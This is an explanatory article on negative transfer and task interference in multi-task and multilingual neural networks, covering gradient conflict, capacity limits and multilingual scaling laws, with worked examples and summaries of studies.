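# Negative transfer and task interference: what breadth costs an AI system, and whether the cost leaves room for narrow ones

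## What are negative transfer and task interference?

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one task that results from training a machine-learning system on other tasks as well. One cause is task interference, which occurs when learning one task makes a shared network worse at another. Negative transfer can make a broad AI system worse at a task than a narrow one, so it matters when choosing between one broad system and several narrow ones. But a network that learns several related tasks together often does better at each of them than a network that learns only that task, which is a large part of why people train broad systems.

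### Tasks, losses and shared weights

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training involves showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, which is called the loss. *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share* (Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a loss together with a dataset. By this definition, translating French into English and translating German into English are different tasks even if the penalty for a wrong word is the same, because the data differ.

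One network can learn several tasks. In a common arrangement, the tasks share most of the weights, called the shared parameters, and each task has its own small output layer. In joint training, the network sees examples of all the tasks mixed together and adjusts its weights to lower the combined loss. In sequential training, it learns one task after another and no longer sees data from earlier tasks unless engineers replay them.

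Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is positive if the other training improves performance over a stated baseline, usually a network trained on the task alone, and negative if it worsens performance. Interference is a narrower term for the process inside the shared network that can cause negative transfer. Usage varies, and Upadhyay and colleagues treat "destructive interference" as another name for negative transfer. The distinction is useful because negative transfer is a measured result and interference is only one explanation for it. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020), for example, also lists noisy data among the possible causes.

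A network with a single weight, w, can show interference. Training on task A alone minimizes the loss (w − 1)², which reaches zero at w = 1. Training on task B alone minimizes (w + 1)², which reaches zero at w = −1. Joint training minimizes the sum, 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. More training does not help, because any small step from there that lowers one loss raises the other. Researchers call this gradient conflict.

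Sequential training gives a more uneven result. Training on task A moves the weight to 1, and training on task B afterwards moves it to −1. Task B ends with a loss of zero and task A with a loss of (−1 − 1)² = 4, four times its loss under joint training. In large networks, a sharp drop in performance on an earlier task after training on a later one is called catastrophic forgetting.

If the network has a second weight, task A can use one and task B the other, and both losses fall to zero whatever the order of training. The tasks have not changed, so the damage came from making them share too little capacity, or room in the network to represent both. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove a more general version for linear regression in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*. If the shared part of the model has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is an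 optimal solution in which every task learns exactly what it would have learned alone. But in that solution nothing transfers between the tasks, so a task with few examples gets no help from the others.

### Worse than what?

Whether training tasks together appears to help or hurt can depend on the baseline. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks, using about four million images from scans of some 600 buildings. The tasks included estimating depth, finding edges, and semantic segmentation (labeling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to). They first compared the shared network with single-task networks of the same size, so four single-task networks together used four times as much computation as the shared one. They also compared it with single-task networks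 small enough that all of them together used no more computation than the shared network.

| Tasks in the shared network | Loss compared with full-size separate networks | Loss compared with separate networks on the same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56% worse | 1.15% worse |
| 3 | 7.23% worse | 4.23% better |
| 4 | 10.69% worse | 4.86% better |
| 5 | 19.00% worse | 0.34% better |

Both columns use the same shared networks, and both comparisons are valid. The middle column is more relevant to a developer who has the resources to run a full-size network for every task, and the right-hand column to a carmaker whose vehicle must do everything on one computer within tens of milliseconds.

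Network size and the amount of data can also reverse the result, even when the type of comparison stays the same. Those figures come from a small network of about 4 million weights, where edge detection did 34.64% worse alongside semantic segmentation than it did alone in a half-size network. In a larger network of 16.5 million weights, the same pairing made edge detection 27.80% better. When Standley and colleagues kept the larger network but cut the number of images to 5% of the original, edge detection again did worse, by 21.93%. Edge detection results were unusually volatile in these experiments, but across all the pairs, results in the small network were almost useless for predicting results in the large one.

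A claim of negative transfer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters held equal. If a team adds ten tasks to a network and keeps the total number of training examples fixed, each task gets fewer examples, and its score may drop even without interference. If the team instead fixes the number of examples per task, the joint network sees far more data than any single-task network and probably uses more computation in training, which may make sharing look better than it is. Model size raises the same difficulty, as the table shows.

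### When sharing helps

In the one-weight example, sharing could only do harm because each task already had all the information it needed. Real tasks have limited, noisy data, so two tasks can help each other even when their correct answers differ.

Suppose two quantities have true averages of 1.0 and 1.1, and each is measured four times with random noise of variance 1. Estimating each quantity from the average of its own four measurements gives an expected squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. Using the average of all eight measurements for both quantities reduces the error from noise to 1/8, or 0.125. However, the pooled average centers on 1.05, which is off by 0.05 from each true value, and this adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The total is 0.1275, about half the error of the separate estimates.

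With n measurements per quantity, pooling reduces the error from noise by 1/(2n) but adds (gap/2)² in bias, where the gap is the difference between the true averages. The reduction shrinks as n grows, while the added bias stays the same. In this example the two cancel at 200 measurements per quantity. At 1,000, the separate estimates have an error of 0.001 and the pooled one an error of 0.003. With a wider gap, the two cancel at fewer measurements. If the true averages were 1.0 and 2.0, pooling would already be worse at four measurements per quantity, with an error of 0.375 against 0.25. The same pair of tasks can therefore show positive transfer when data are scarce and negative transfer when they are plentiful.

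Statisticians know this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, describes transfer learning in the same terms. The corresponding effect in neural networks has been known since the 1990s. Caruana named it "statistical data amplification" in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*. If two tasks depend on the same input feature, and the noise in their labels is independent, a network can learn the feature better by averaging over both. As in the pooling example, this helps only when one task has too few examples of its own.

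Standley and colleagues found that, in their larger network, pairing tasks improved performance by 13.54% on average with the full dataset but by only 2.6% with a twentieth of it. The pooling example suggests the opposite, that sharing should help most when data are scarce.

One possible reason is that a network shares features of the input as well as a final answer, so other tasks may change what it can learn as well as how fast. Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2025), in *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, tested this on 244 tasks, each predicting which chemical compounds act on a particular protein. They trained on growing portions of the data and fitted a curve to each task's score, with separate parameters for how quickly the score rises and for the ceiling it approaches. Gains from joint training correlated with a higher ceiling (rank correlation of about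 0.5) but had little or no relation to the speed parameters. Part of this correlation probably comes from the method, since a curve that ends higher will tend to have a higher fitted ceiling. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of sharing features need not fade with more data the way the benefit of pooling does. Joint training significantly improved 137 of the 244 tasks on one standard score and 94 on another.

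### From multitask learning to the modern definitions

The idea of transfer is older than machine learning. Educational psychologists used the term for the effect that learning one thing has on learning or doing another, and they knew the effect could be harmful. A standard example is a driver used to a manual gearbox who reaches for the clutch in an automatic car.

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) argued for training a network on several tasks at once. In one experiment, a small network learned to steer a simulated vehicle from a strip of 32 pixels showing the road. Adding eight further tasks, such as locating the edges of the road and telling whether it had one lane or two, cut the steering error by 15.9% compared with the best single-task network and by 27.7% compared with the average one. To test whether the content of the extra tasks was responsible, Caruana shuffled their labels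 at random among the training examples, and the advantage disappeared.

The same paper contains early signs that joint training can hurt some tasks. A robot had to predict what its sensors would register 1, 2, 4 and 8 meters ahead. Joint training reduced the error by 10.9% at 8 meters but raised it by 2.7% at 1 meter, though that increase was small enough to be chance. Caruana conjectured that sharing may help hard tasks most, possibly at the expense of easy ones, and advised testing it on each problem. The extra tasks were there to improve the main one, not to produce a model that does many jobs, and their outputs could go unused after training. A system can therefore be trained on many tasks even if it will be used for only one.

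Zhang and colleagues trace the study of negative transfer in machine learning to a 2005 workshop paper by Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues, *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*. The paper used data from 21 participants to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, given between 2 and 32 of that person's past decisions plus the decisions of someone else. Data from a similar person helped and data from a dissimilar person hurt, but both effects weakened as the number of the target person's own examples increased. Here, too, how well the method did depended on the baseline. It could reduce the other person's influence when the two people's data disagreed, and it almost always did at least as well as merging their data, but for many pairs it did worse than ignoring the other person.

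The formal definition now in use comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. Let A be a training algorithm, T the data for the target task, S the data from another task, and R the expected loss on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

that is, when the algorithm does worse with the other task's data than without them. The difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. The same algorithm has to appear on both sides. If one compared A with the best conceivable method for the target task alone, a deficit might reflect a weakness of A and have nothing to do with the extra data. Wang and colleagues also point out that the verdict is relative to how much target data there is. With no labeled examples of the target task, the baseline is little better than guessing, and almost any other data will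 look helpful. With an abundance of them, data from even a slightly different task can hurt.

Recent papers define negative transfer with varying strictness. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) defines it simply as training on additional tasks degrading performance. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of four monitoring tasks at an experimental fusion reactor in China, applies a stricter rule and counts negative transfer if even one task falls below its single-task baseline. By that rule, the ten best ordinary joint models all showed negative transfer. Each was worse than the baseline at predicting plasma disruptions but better at another of the four tasks, so an average over the tasks could have hidden the loss. When the researchers used teacher models to guide the joint training, the ten best models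 beat the baseline on all four tasks, which shows that the loss was avoidable.

The most capable AI systems today are generalists, single models meant to serve many unlike domains. Some proposals for safer AI would rely instead on specialists, each trained or adapted for one task or domain, on the assumption that a system with narrow abilities is easier to control. If breadth hurts performance, specialists might perform nearly as well as generalists, and could even outperform them at their own tasks. But in the one-weight example, adding a second weight was enough to remove the loss in performance, and a large network has billions of weights. The pooling example also suggests a problem for specialists, since a task with little data of its own does badly when trained alone. Could narrow systems match general ones, and would they still do so as both grow?

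## Why does learning one task damage another?

Most explanations of interference rest on one of two mechanisms. In gradient conflict, a single training step changes the weights in a way that improves one task but makes another worse. In competition for capacity, the network lacks room to represent everything in its training data, so even after training it performs worse on rare or complicated tasks. Limited capacity is also one cause of gradient conflict.

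### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Write g_i for the gradient of task i's loss and η (eta) for the size of the step. A step on task i changes the weights by −ηg_i, and the loss L_j of another task j then changes by approximately

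change in L_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j).

The dot product g_i · g_j is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If it is positive, a step on task i also lowers the loss on task j. If it is negative, the step raises that loss. If it is zero, the gradients are orthogonal and a small step on one task leaves the other almost unchanged. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the formula from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope at one point. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) had already proposed training networks to maximize these dot products.

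The one-weight network from the previous section illustrates the formula. Its losses are (w − 1)² for task A and (w + 1)² for task B. At w = 0 their gradients are −2 and 2, so the dot product is −4. A step on task A with η = 0.01 moves the weight to 0.02. The formula gives a rise of 0.04 in task B's loss, and the actual rise is 0.0404. But at w = −2 the gradients are −6 and −2, so the dot product is 12, and a step on task A with the same η lowers task B's loss by about 0.12.

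The same two tasks can agree at one point in training and conflict at another. Suppose training on task A alone moves the weight w from −2 to 1. Task B's loss falls from 1 to 0 as w reaches −1, then climbs to 4. Task B ends up with four times its original loss, even though the gradients agreed at the start. The formula is reliable for one small step, but predicting the result of a whole training run would mean recomputing the gradients at every step.

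Researchers usually report the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (the same direction). Dividing by the lengths makes gradients easy to compare but discards their relative lengths, which also affect whether one task damages another. In joint training, each step follows the sum of the tasks' gradients. If two gradients are equally long, a small step cannot raise either loss, whatever the angle between them. But suppose task i's gradient has length 1, task j's has length 3, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. The dot product of task i's gradient with the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so a small step raises task i's loss. A task with large gradients can therefore damage a task with small ones even when their directions conflict only moderately.

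### How often gradients conflict in language models

Conflict is rare when large language models learn from mixed text. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured it in two networks. One had a billion weights and learned from text in six languages. The other had 750 million weights and learned from six kinds of English text, including books, news, forums and Wikipedia. At intervals during training, the researchers computed a gradient for each language or kind of text and compared the gradients in pairs.

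Gradients from different languages seldom had a cosine similarity below −0.1, and the similarity was higher for closely related languages such as English and German. It was mostly positive between the kinds of English text. In both networks, similarity started high and declined during training, much as in the one-weight example, where the two tasks push the weight in the same direction while it is far from both solutions and in opposite directions once it lies between them. In a smaller model trained on English and Hindi, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient did about as well as plain mixing, which is to be expected if there was little conflict to remove.

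Part of the explanation may be geometric. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d-dimensional space typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or about 0.00003 when d is a billion. Unrelated gradients in a very large network are therefore close to orthogonal by default.

But joint training can worsen performance even when conflict is low. Li and colleagues also trained networks of the same size on one language at a time, and the table shows the perplexity of their billion-weight models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

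| Training text | English | Hindi | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language only | 9.30 | 3.87 | 7.72 |
| English and Hindi | 10.60 | 4.22 | – |
| English, Hindi and German | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 |

Performance on every language fell as others were added to the training data. But every run lasted 120,000 steps, so a model trained on three languages saw only a third as much English as the English-only model. That difference alone could explain the drop in performance.

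The English mixtures gave a different result, with breadth clearly helping the larger model. At 750 million weights, the model trained on all six kinds of text averaged 46.4% correct across four tests, compared with 43.6% for the best model trained on one kind. At 110 million weights, the mixed model scored 36.2% and a model trained only on web pages scored 37.2%, but guessing would score about 30%, so the gap between these small models may mean little.

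These gradient measurements are limited evidence. The models were small by current standards and saw only about 31 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Li and colleagues measured only pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measurements also averaged over the whole network, so conflict in one part could cancel agreement in another. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning on several domains, found nearly orthogonal gradients across the whole model but consistent conflict in some modules and consistent agreement in others. It presents this only as a hint about where interference occurs. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) likewise found that conflict between chat and mathematics during reinforcement learning varied greatly from module to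 module.

It also matters when gradient conflict is measured. When joint training has fully converged, the tasks' gradients sum to zero, so unless every gradient is zero, at least two must have a negative dot product. Conflict at that stage is a sign that the network cannot satisfy all its tasks at once, but a training run that stops early may never reach that stage.

### Does conflict predict damage?

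Two experiments from 2026 suggest that measuring conflict often does not reveal which tasks will suffer, although it should if conflict caused most of the damage.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it further on mathematics, science, logic or code. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for its own good answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the trained task by 4.0 percentage points on average and lowered it on the other three by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the trained task by 6.8 points and on the others by 2.3.

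The researchers then compared the total change that each kind of training had made to the weights. Changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks were almost exactly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of around 0.00001. Changes from supervised fine-tuning overlapped heavily, with similarities between about 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. If overlap were a sign of help, supervised fine-tuning should have done less damage to the untrained tasks, at least for pairs with positive similarity. Its changes were also more than 200 times larger, and the small-step formula may no longer hold for changes this large, as in the one-weight example, where training on task A carried the weight past task B's solution.

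Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested the prediction more directly. They trained a small network to draw colored grids from descriptions and answer questions about the grids. Across 63 configurations, they varied the data mix, the random starting point and how they combined the two tasks' gradients. The amount of conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final average score on the two tasks, and the margin of error included zero. When they progressively suppressed the conflict and kept everything else fixed, the final scores did not improve.

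Although this was a toy problem, there was real damage to predict: most configurations mastered the drawing task, but all nine that combined the gradients in one particular way failed at it completely. Another measurement, the effective rank of the network's internal features, predicted the scores much better. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the features occupy, which is closer to a measure of how much of its capacity the network is using.

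### Competition for capacity

A shortage of room can produce gradient conflict. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks on pairs of simple logic tasks and varied the number of units in the shared layer. With three units, networks learning the two hardest tasks together got about 87% of the answers right on each. Across all the pairs, the average cosine similarity between the gradients was about −0.81. With seven or more units, every network learned both its tasks perfectly. Conflict was weaker in the wider networks but did not disappear, so some of it must have been harmless. Results were less consistent in larger models. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights by training small sets of added weights, conflict generally became less frequent as those sets grew, but in an older and smaller model the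 trend depended on the pair of tasks.

Which tasks suffer when room runs short? Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, answer this for a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks. The network compresses each input into N numbers, where N is its width, and each task has its own output layer that reads those numbers. A task depends on several features of the input, and some matter more than others. The strength of a feature is the amount by which the task's loss falls when the network represents it. Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as

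utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

They prove that the network with the lowest total loss represents the N features with the highest utility and none of the rest.

In this example, two tasks each have four features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The table ranks these features for two mixtures of training data.

| Rank | Common task 95%, rare task 5% | Common task 88%, rare task 12% |
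|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first feature: 0.950 | Common, first feature: 0.880 |
| 2 | Common, second feature: 0.238 | Common, second feature: 0.220 |
| 3 | Common, third feature: 0.106 | Rare, first feature: 0.120 |
| 4 | Common, fourth feature: 0.059 | Common, third feature: 0.098 |
| 5 | Rare, first feature: 0.050 | Common, fourth feature: 0.055 |
| 6 | Rare, second feature: 0.013 | Rare, second feature: 0.030 |

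With the first mixture, a network of width 4 learns all of the common task and none of the rare one, because learning the rare task's most important feature would reduce the total loss less than learning the common task's least important one. With the second mixture, the same network learns the rare task's first feature, which accounts for 70% of that task's total strength, instead of the common task's fourth. The switch happens abruptly when the rare task exceeds 1/17 of the data (about 5.9%).

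This is negative transfer as defined earlier, because a network of width 4 trained only on the rare task would learn all of the task's four features. A network of width 8 would learn everything in both tasks, so there would be no negative transfer.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about facts. It compares a well-trained language model to someone filling a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable items. When a fact-dense source is a small part of a training mixture dominated by web text, its facts are worth storing only if the model's capacity or the source's share exceeds a threshold.

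Huang and colleagues checked their ranking by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks, and the losses closely followed the predictions. More training did not help the tasks that missed out. When the researchers extended runs from 100,000 steps to a million, those tasks stayed about where they had been. That fits the standard scaling law for language models, in which the loss is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

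Here N is the number of weights rather than the width, D is the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so a small model has a minimum loss that only a larger one can beat.

### The update-and-forget loop

The ranking describes the best possible network of a given width. Huang and colleagues also explain how training reaches that network, and why a small network does not retain a rare task even though it learns something each time the task appears.

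Their simplest case is a network with one unit and two tasks, each with a single feature. The unit can point toward either feature or somewhere in between. If θ is its angle from the common task's feature, the common task has a loss of sin²θ and the rare task a loss of cos²θ. Turning toward one feature means turning away from the other, so the two gradients are exactly opposed. The tasks have nothing in common and conflict only because the network lacks a second unit.

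Now suppose that the unit already points almost directly at the common task's feature. An example of the rare task turns it slightly away, and each step on the common task then multiplies the angle by about 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01, 82% of the angle remains after ten common-task steps and 13% after a hundred. By the time the rare task comes round again, the network has lost most of what it learned from it.

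A wider network avoids the loop because it can finish learning the common tasks. A task produces gradients only to the extent that the network still makes errors on it, and Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the common tasks' gradient that shrinks as the network represents more of those tasks. Once little remains to be represented, further common examples barely change the weights, so the network retains what it has learned about the rare task until that task appears again. In the first-order formula, the dot product is small because the common tasks' gradient is small, whatever its direction.

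To isolate the effect of forgetting, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task as the gaps grew longer, and the decline was much steeper in narrow networks.

### A test in language models

The simplified network lacks most of a language model's complexity, so Huang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo, an openly published language-model design. They trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, with examples of two invented tasks inserted.

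Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that showed whether the first had the lower value. In the modular addition task, the third token was the one whose value equaled the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail. Because the tasks were unlikely to occur in ordinary text, the researchers could control how often they appeared in training, from about a thousand examples per batch of text down to one every ten batches.

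Larger models learned rarer tasks, and each model learned the more frequent ones first. When the inserted task appeared at least ten times per batch, models of all sizes reached similar losses on it by the time they had reached similar losses on ordinary text, though larger models needed less data to get there. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, each at a different loss, while the larger ones continued. The task was again harder to learn when the same total number of examples was spaced further apart.

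The researchers then looked for interference in the gradients. Every 100 batches, they inserted 100 comparison examples and estimated the gradient of the comparison task over all its examples. They compared this with the gradient from the rest of the text, using only the units most involved in the task in the first layer where the models represented it. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.10 (spread 0.09) in the model with 20 million weights and 0.00008 (spread 0.02) in the model with a billion.

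This is the weakest part of the argument. By the first-order formula, a similarity of 0.10 would mean that ordinary text was slightly helping the comparison task. Huang and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign of random collisions, because the small model's similarity varied widely from batch to batch. The fall in the spread supports that interpretation better than the fall in the average does. Random directions also overlap less when there are more dimensions, so some fall is expected from geometry alone. That does not count against the proposed mechanism, which depends on larger networks having more room, but it makes the measurement weak evidence that the mechanism explains the difference in learning.

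The behavioral results are stronger, though Huang and colleagues note limits. They did not test models with more than 4 billion weights, or models trained for much longer than their size would normally warrant. In OLMo, they varied task frequency but not complexity, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They also present their account as one of several compatible explanations, since larger models can also represent more complicated functions and learn more from each example.

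A small model that fails to learn a rare task may still be capable of learning it. In the simplified experiments, every task was within the capacity of the networks that failed to learn it, and further training after the main run can often add a skill that a small language model missed. Increasing a task's share of the data may also be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model. A developer who cares about one uncommon skill could take that approach to its extreme by training a specialist.

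### What changes as networks grow

The utility ranking gives a rough estimate of how much increasing a model's size can help. Suppose one common task competes with one rare task, and the strengths of each task's features fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on indefinitely. The common task's features rank first until their utility drops below that of the rare task's first feature. The number that rank ahead of it is about the square root of the ratio between the two tasks' frequencies. With a ratio of 95 to 5, that is a little over 4, as in the table. If the rare task appears once in a million examples, about 1,000 features rank ahead of it, and making the rare task 100 times more frequent cuts that number to about 100.

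The estimate depends strongly on how complicated the common task is. If strengths fell off more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about a million features would come first. Negative transfer therefore doesn't end at any single network size. If a developer enlarges the network and keeps the task mixture fixed, the damage should, on the capacity account, disappear one task at a time, generally starting with the most common and simplest. If the developer keeps adding tasks, each makes up a smaller share of the data and faces more competition, so the network may have to grow just to keep the damage constant. Multilingual scaling laws are attempts to measure this relationship for languages.

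A larger network should also have less gradient conflict when the cause is chance overlap or limited capacity. Greater size cannot help when two tasks require different answers to the same input. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so no network can define it correctly for both languages from the word alone. Specifying the language solves the problem at any network size. Huang and colleagues' simplified networks avoid such contradictions because each task has its own output layer and the task is always identified.

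Their tasks also share no features, so learning one could never help with another. In real mixtures of tasks, help and harm occur together. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) measured them separately in image-recognition networks of different sizes. Joint training made the smallest network worse overall, though it still showed some positive transfer, and made the largest network better overall, though it still showed some interference.

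Neither mechanism explains the effect of having little data. When Standley and colleagues trained their larger vision network on fewer images, performance on edge detection dropped again, although the network's capacity was unchanged. The utility ranking assumes an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and the first-order formula describes the loss at a given moment, so neither addresses how well a network generalizes from a small sample.

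Spare capacity also helps only if training uses it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model that had room for all four of their tasks, since supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of the four improved its accuracy on every one. When they used the same method on one task after another, accuracy on all four fell below its starting level, with logic dropping from 31% to 9%. Reinforcement learning on the tasks in sequence raised accuracy on all four, and logic reached 43%.

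## Does adding languages make a model worse at each one?

Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it worse at languages with plenty of text and can make it better at languages with little. Researchers call the loss the curse of multilinguality. This kind of negative transfer is unusually well measured because text exists in hundreds of languages and one test, predicting missing or upcoming words, works for all of them. In most studies, larger models lose less. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the number of languages and how much from the way developers divide the training text among them.

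### How the curse got its name

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) named this problem the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, which introduced XLM-R, a model trained to fill in hidden words in text from 100 languages. They first trained smaller models, all with the same architecture, on between 7 and 100 languages. They tested these on XNLI, which measures how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

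Widening the network brought a 30-language model back to the level of the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model still lagged behind. Conneau and colleagues attributed this gap to the vocabulary, the list of words and word pieces into which a model divides text. Every model had 150,000 entries, however many languages shared them. In a separate test on 100 languages, a larger vocabulary raised accuracy even though the total number of weights stayed the same, so some of the original loss in accuracy came from having too few word pieces.

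The same paper compared a 7-language model with seven single-language models. With training text from the web, the single-language models averaged 77.5% on XNLI and the 7-language model 76.2%. But the 7-language model was trained on the task only in English. When it was trained on translated examples in all seven languages, it scored 80.0%. XLM-R itself, with 550 million weights, came within one point of RoBERTa, a strong English-only model, on a set of English tests.

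In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) compared models trained on English plus one of six other languages with models of the same design trained on the other language alone. The single-language models did better on average at finding names (86.9 against 84.7), labeling parts of speech (91.4 against 88.4) and answering questions (62.0 against 58.6).

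Until then, researchers had mostly reported such losses in languages with a lot of text. But the score for finding names in Telugu, which had 0.3 million sentences to English's 44.6 million, fell by almost six points. Swahili had even less text, but its score rose by a point, probably because the Swahili-only model had overfitted, learning its few examples too closely and doing worse on new text. When the researchers cut French and Russian to 100,000 sentences each, the bilingual models did better than the single-language ones in those languages too.

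### Help for small languages, harm for large ones

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured this pattern across 252 languages with more than 10,000 small models. They trained each multilingual model on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of text in one target language, plus up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. The target text and its division into tokens stayed the same, so neither could explain a change in performance. They then estimated how much target text a single-language model would need to do equally well.

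For languages with 1 million tokens, adding similar languages helped the largest models as much as 33% more text in the original language would have. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages harmed those models as much as removing 63% of the original language's text. Smaller models gained less and lost more, and the figures for the smallest were 12% and 88%.

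The pooling example from the first section has the same reversal, but it does not explain why similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones when target text was plentiful. When target text was scarce, similar languages helped more, as one would expect.

The largest of these models had about 46 million weights, tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues still predicted that a model able to hold tens of well-documented languages without loss would be "far too large to be practical". Later measurements on larger models give a much lower estimate.

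### A scaling law for languages

Those measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who carried out 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To study the curse, they trained models of different sizes on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving every language in a mixture an equal share. Using these and models trained on one or two languages, they fitted the law

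L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

L is the loss on one language, K is the number of languages in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in that one language. With K = 1, this is the standard scaling law from the previous section. Each term has a separate meaning:

- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
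- A·K^φ / N^α is the loss from limited size. If φ is positive, adding languages increases this loss, as if the network had become smaller.
- B·K^ψ / D^β is the loss from limited text. If ψ is negative, adding languages reduces this loss, because text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one.

The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so the law includes both a cost and a benefit from adding languages. Which is larger depends on what the developer holds fixed. The table shows what these values imply when the number of languages grows tenfold and the network stays the same size.

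| What stays fixed | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|
| Text per language | 29% higher | 9% lower |
| Total text | 29% higher | 28% higher |

(The last figure needs a value for β, and the results that Longpre and colleagues report imply about 0.15.)

In a model that reaches its loss with the least computation, the same results imply that limited text accounts for about three times as much loss as limited size, so the 9% fall almost cancels the 29% rise. The law therefore predicts hardly any curse for such a model if every language keeps its text, but a substantial one if the languages share a fixed total of text. It also predicts a curse in models that are small for the amount of text they are trained on, because limited size then accounts for more of the loss. That fits the harm Chang and colleagues found when they trained very small models on a billion tokens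 of the target language.

A developer can also use the law to work out how much to enlarge a model when the number of languages, K, grows by a factor of r and the loss must not change. The loss from limited size stays constant if N is multiplied by r^(φ/α), and the loss from limited text stays constant if D is multiplied by r^(ψ/β). Because ψ is negative, D shrinks. The total amount of text is K times D, so it is multiplied by r^(1 + ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues prove that this scaling keeps the loss constant with the least compute, provided the original model already used the least compute for its loss.

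A model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much total text to cover four times as many languages, which is 32% less text per language. Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by total tokens, so it grows by a factor of about 3.8. In general, multiplying the number of languages by r multiplies training computation by r^0.97.

### One model for 100 languages, or 100 models?

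An exponent of 0.97 is so close to 1 that a joint model saves little computation over separate ones. The table below extrapolates the law to 100 languages. Longpre and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it goes well beyond the 50 languages in their largest mixture. Each figure is a multiple of what a single-language model would need to reach the same loss.

| | One joint model | 100 separate models |
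|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 87 | 100 |
| Training text in total | 28 | 100 |
| Parameters to store | 3 | 100 |
| Parameters at work on each token | 3 | 1 |

Training the joint model takes 13% less computation, but using it takes about three times as much per token because every token passes through three times as many parameters. Processing a token in use takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so the saving would be gone once the joint model had processed about 19 times as many tokens as one single-language model trained on. A popular system would soon pass that point. A mixture of experts could reduce the extra computation because it uses only some of its parameters on each token.

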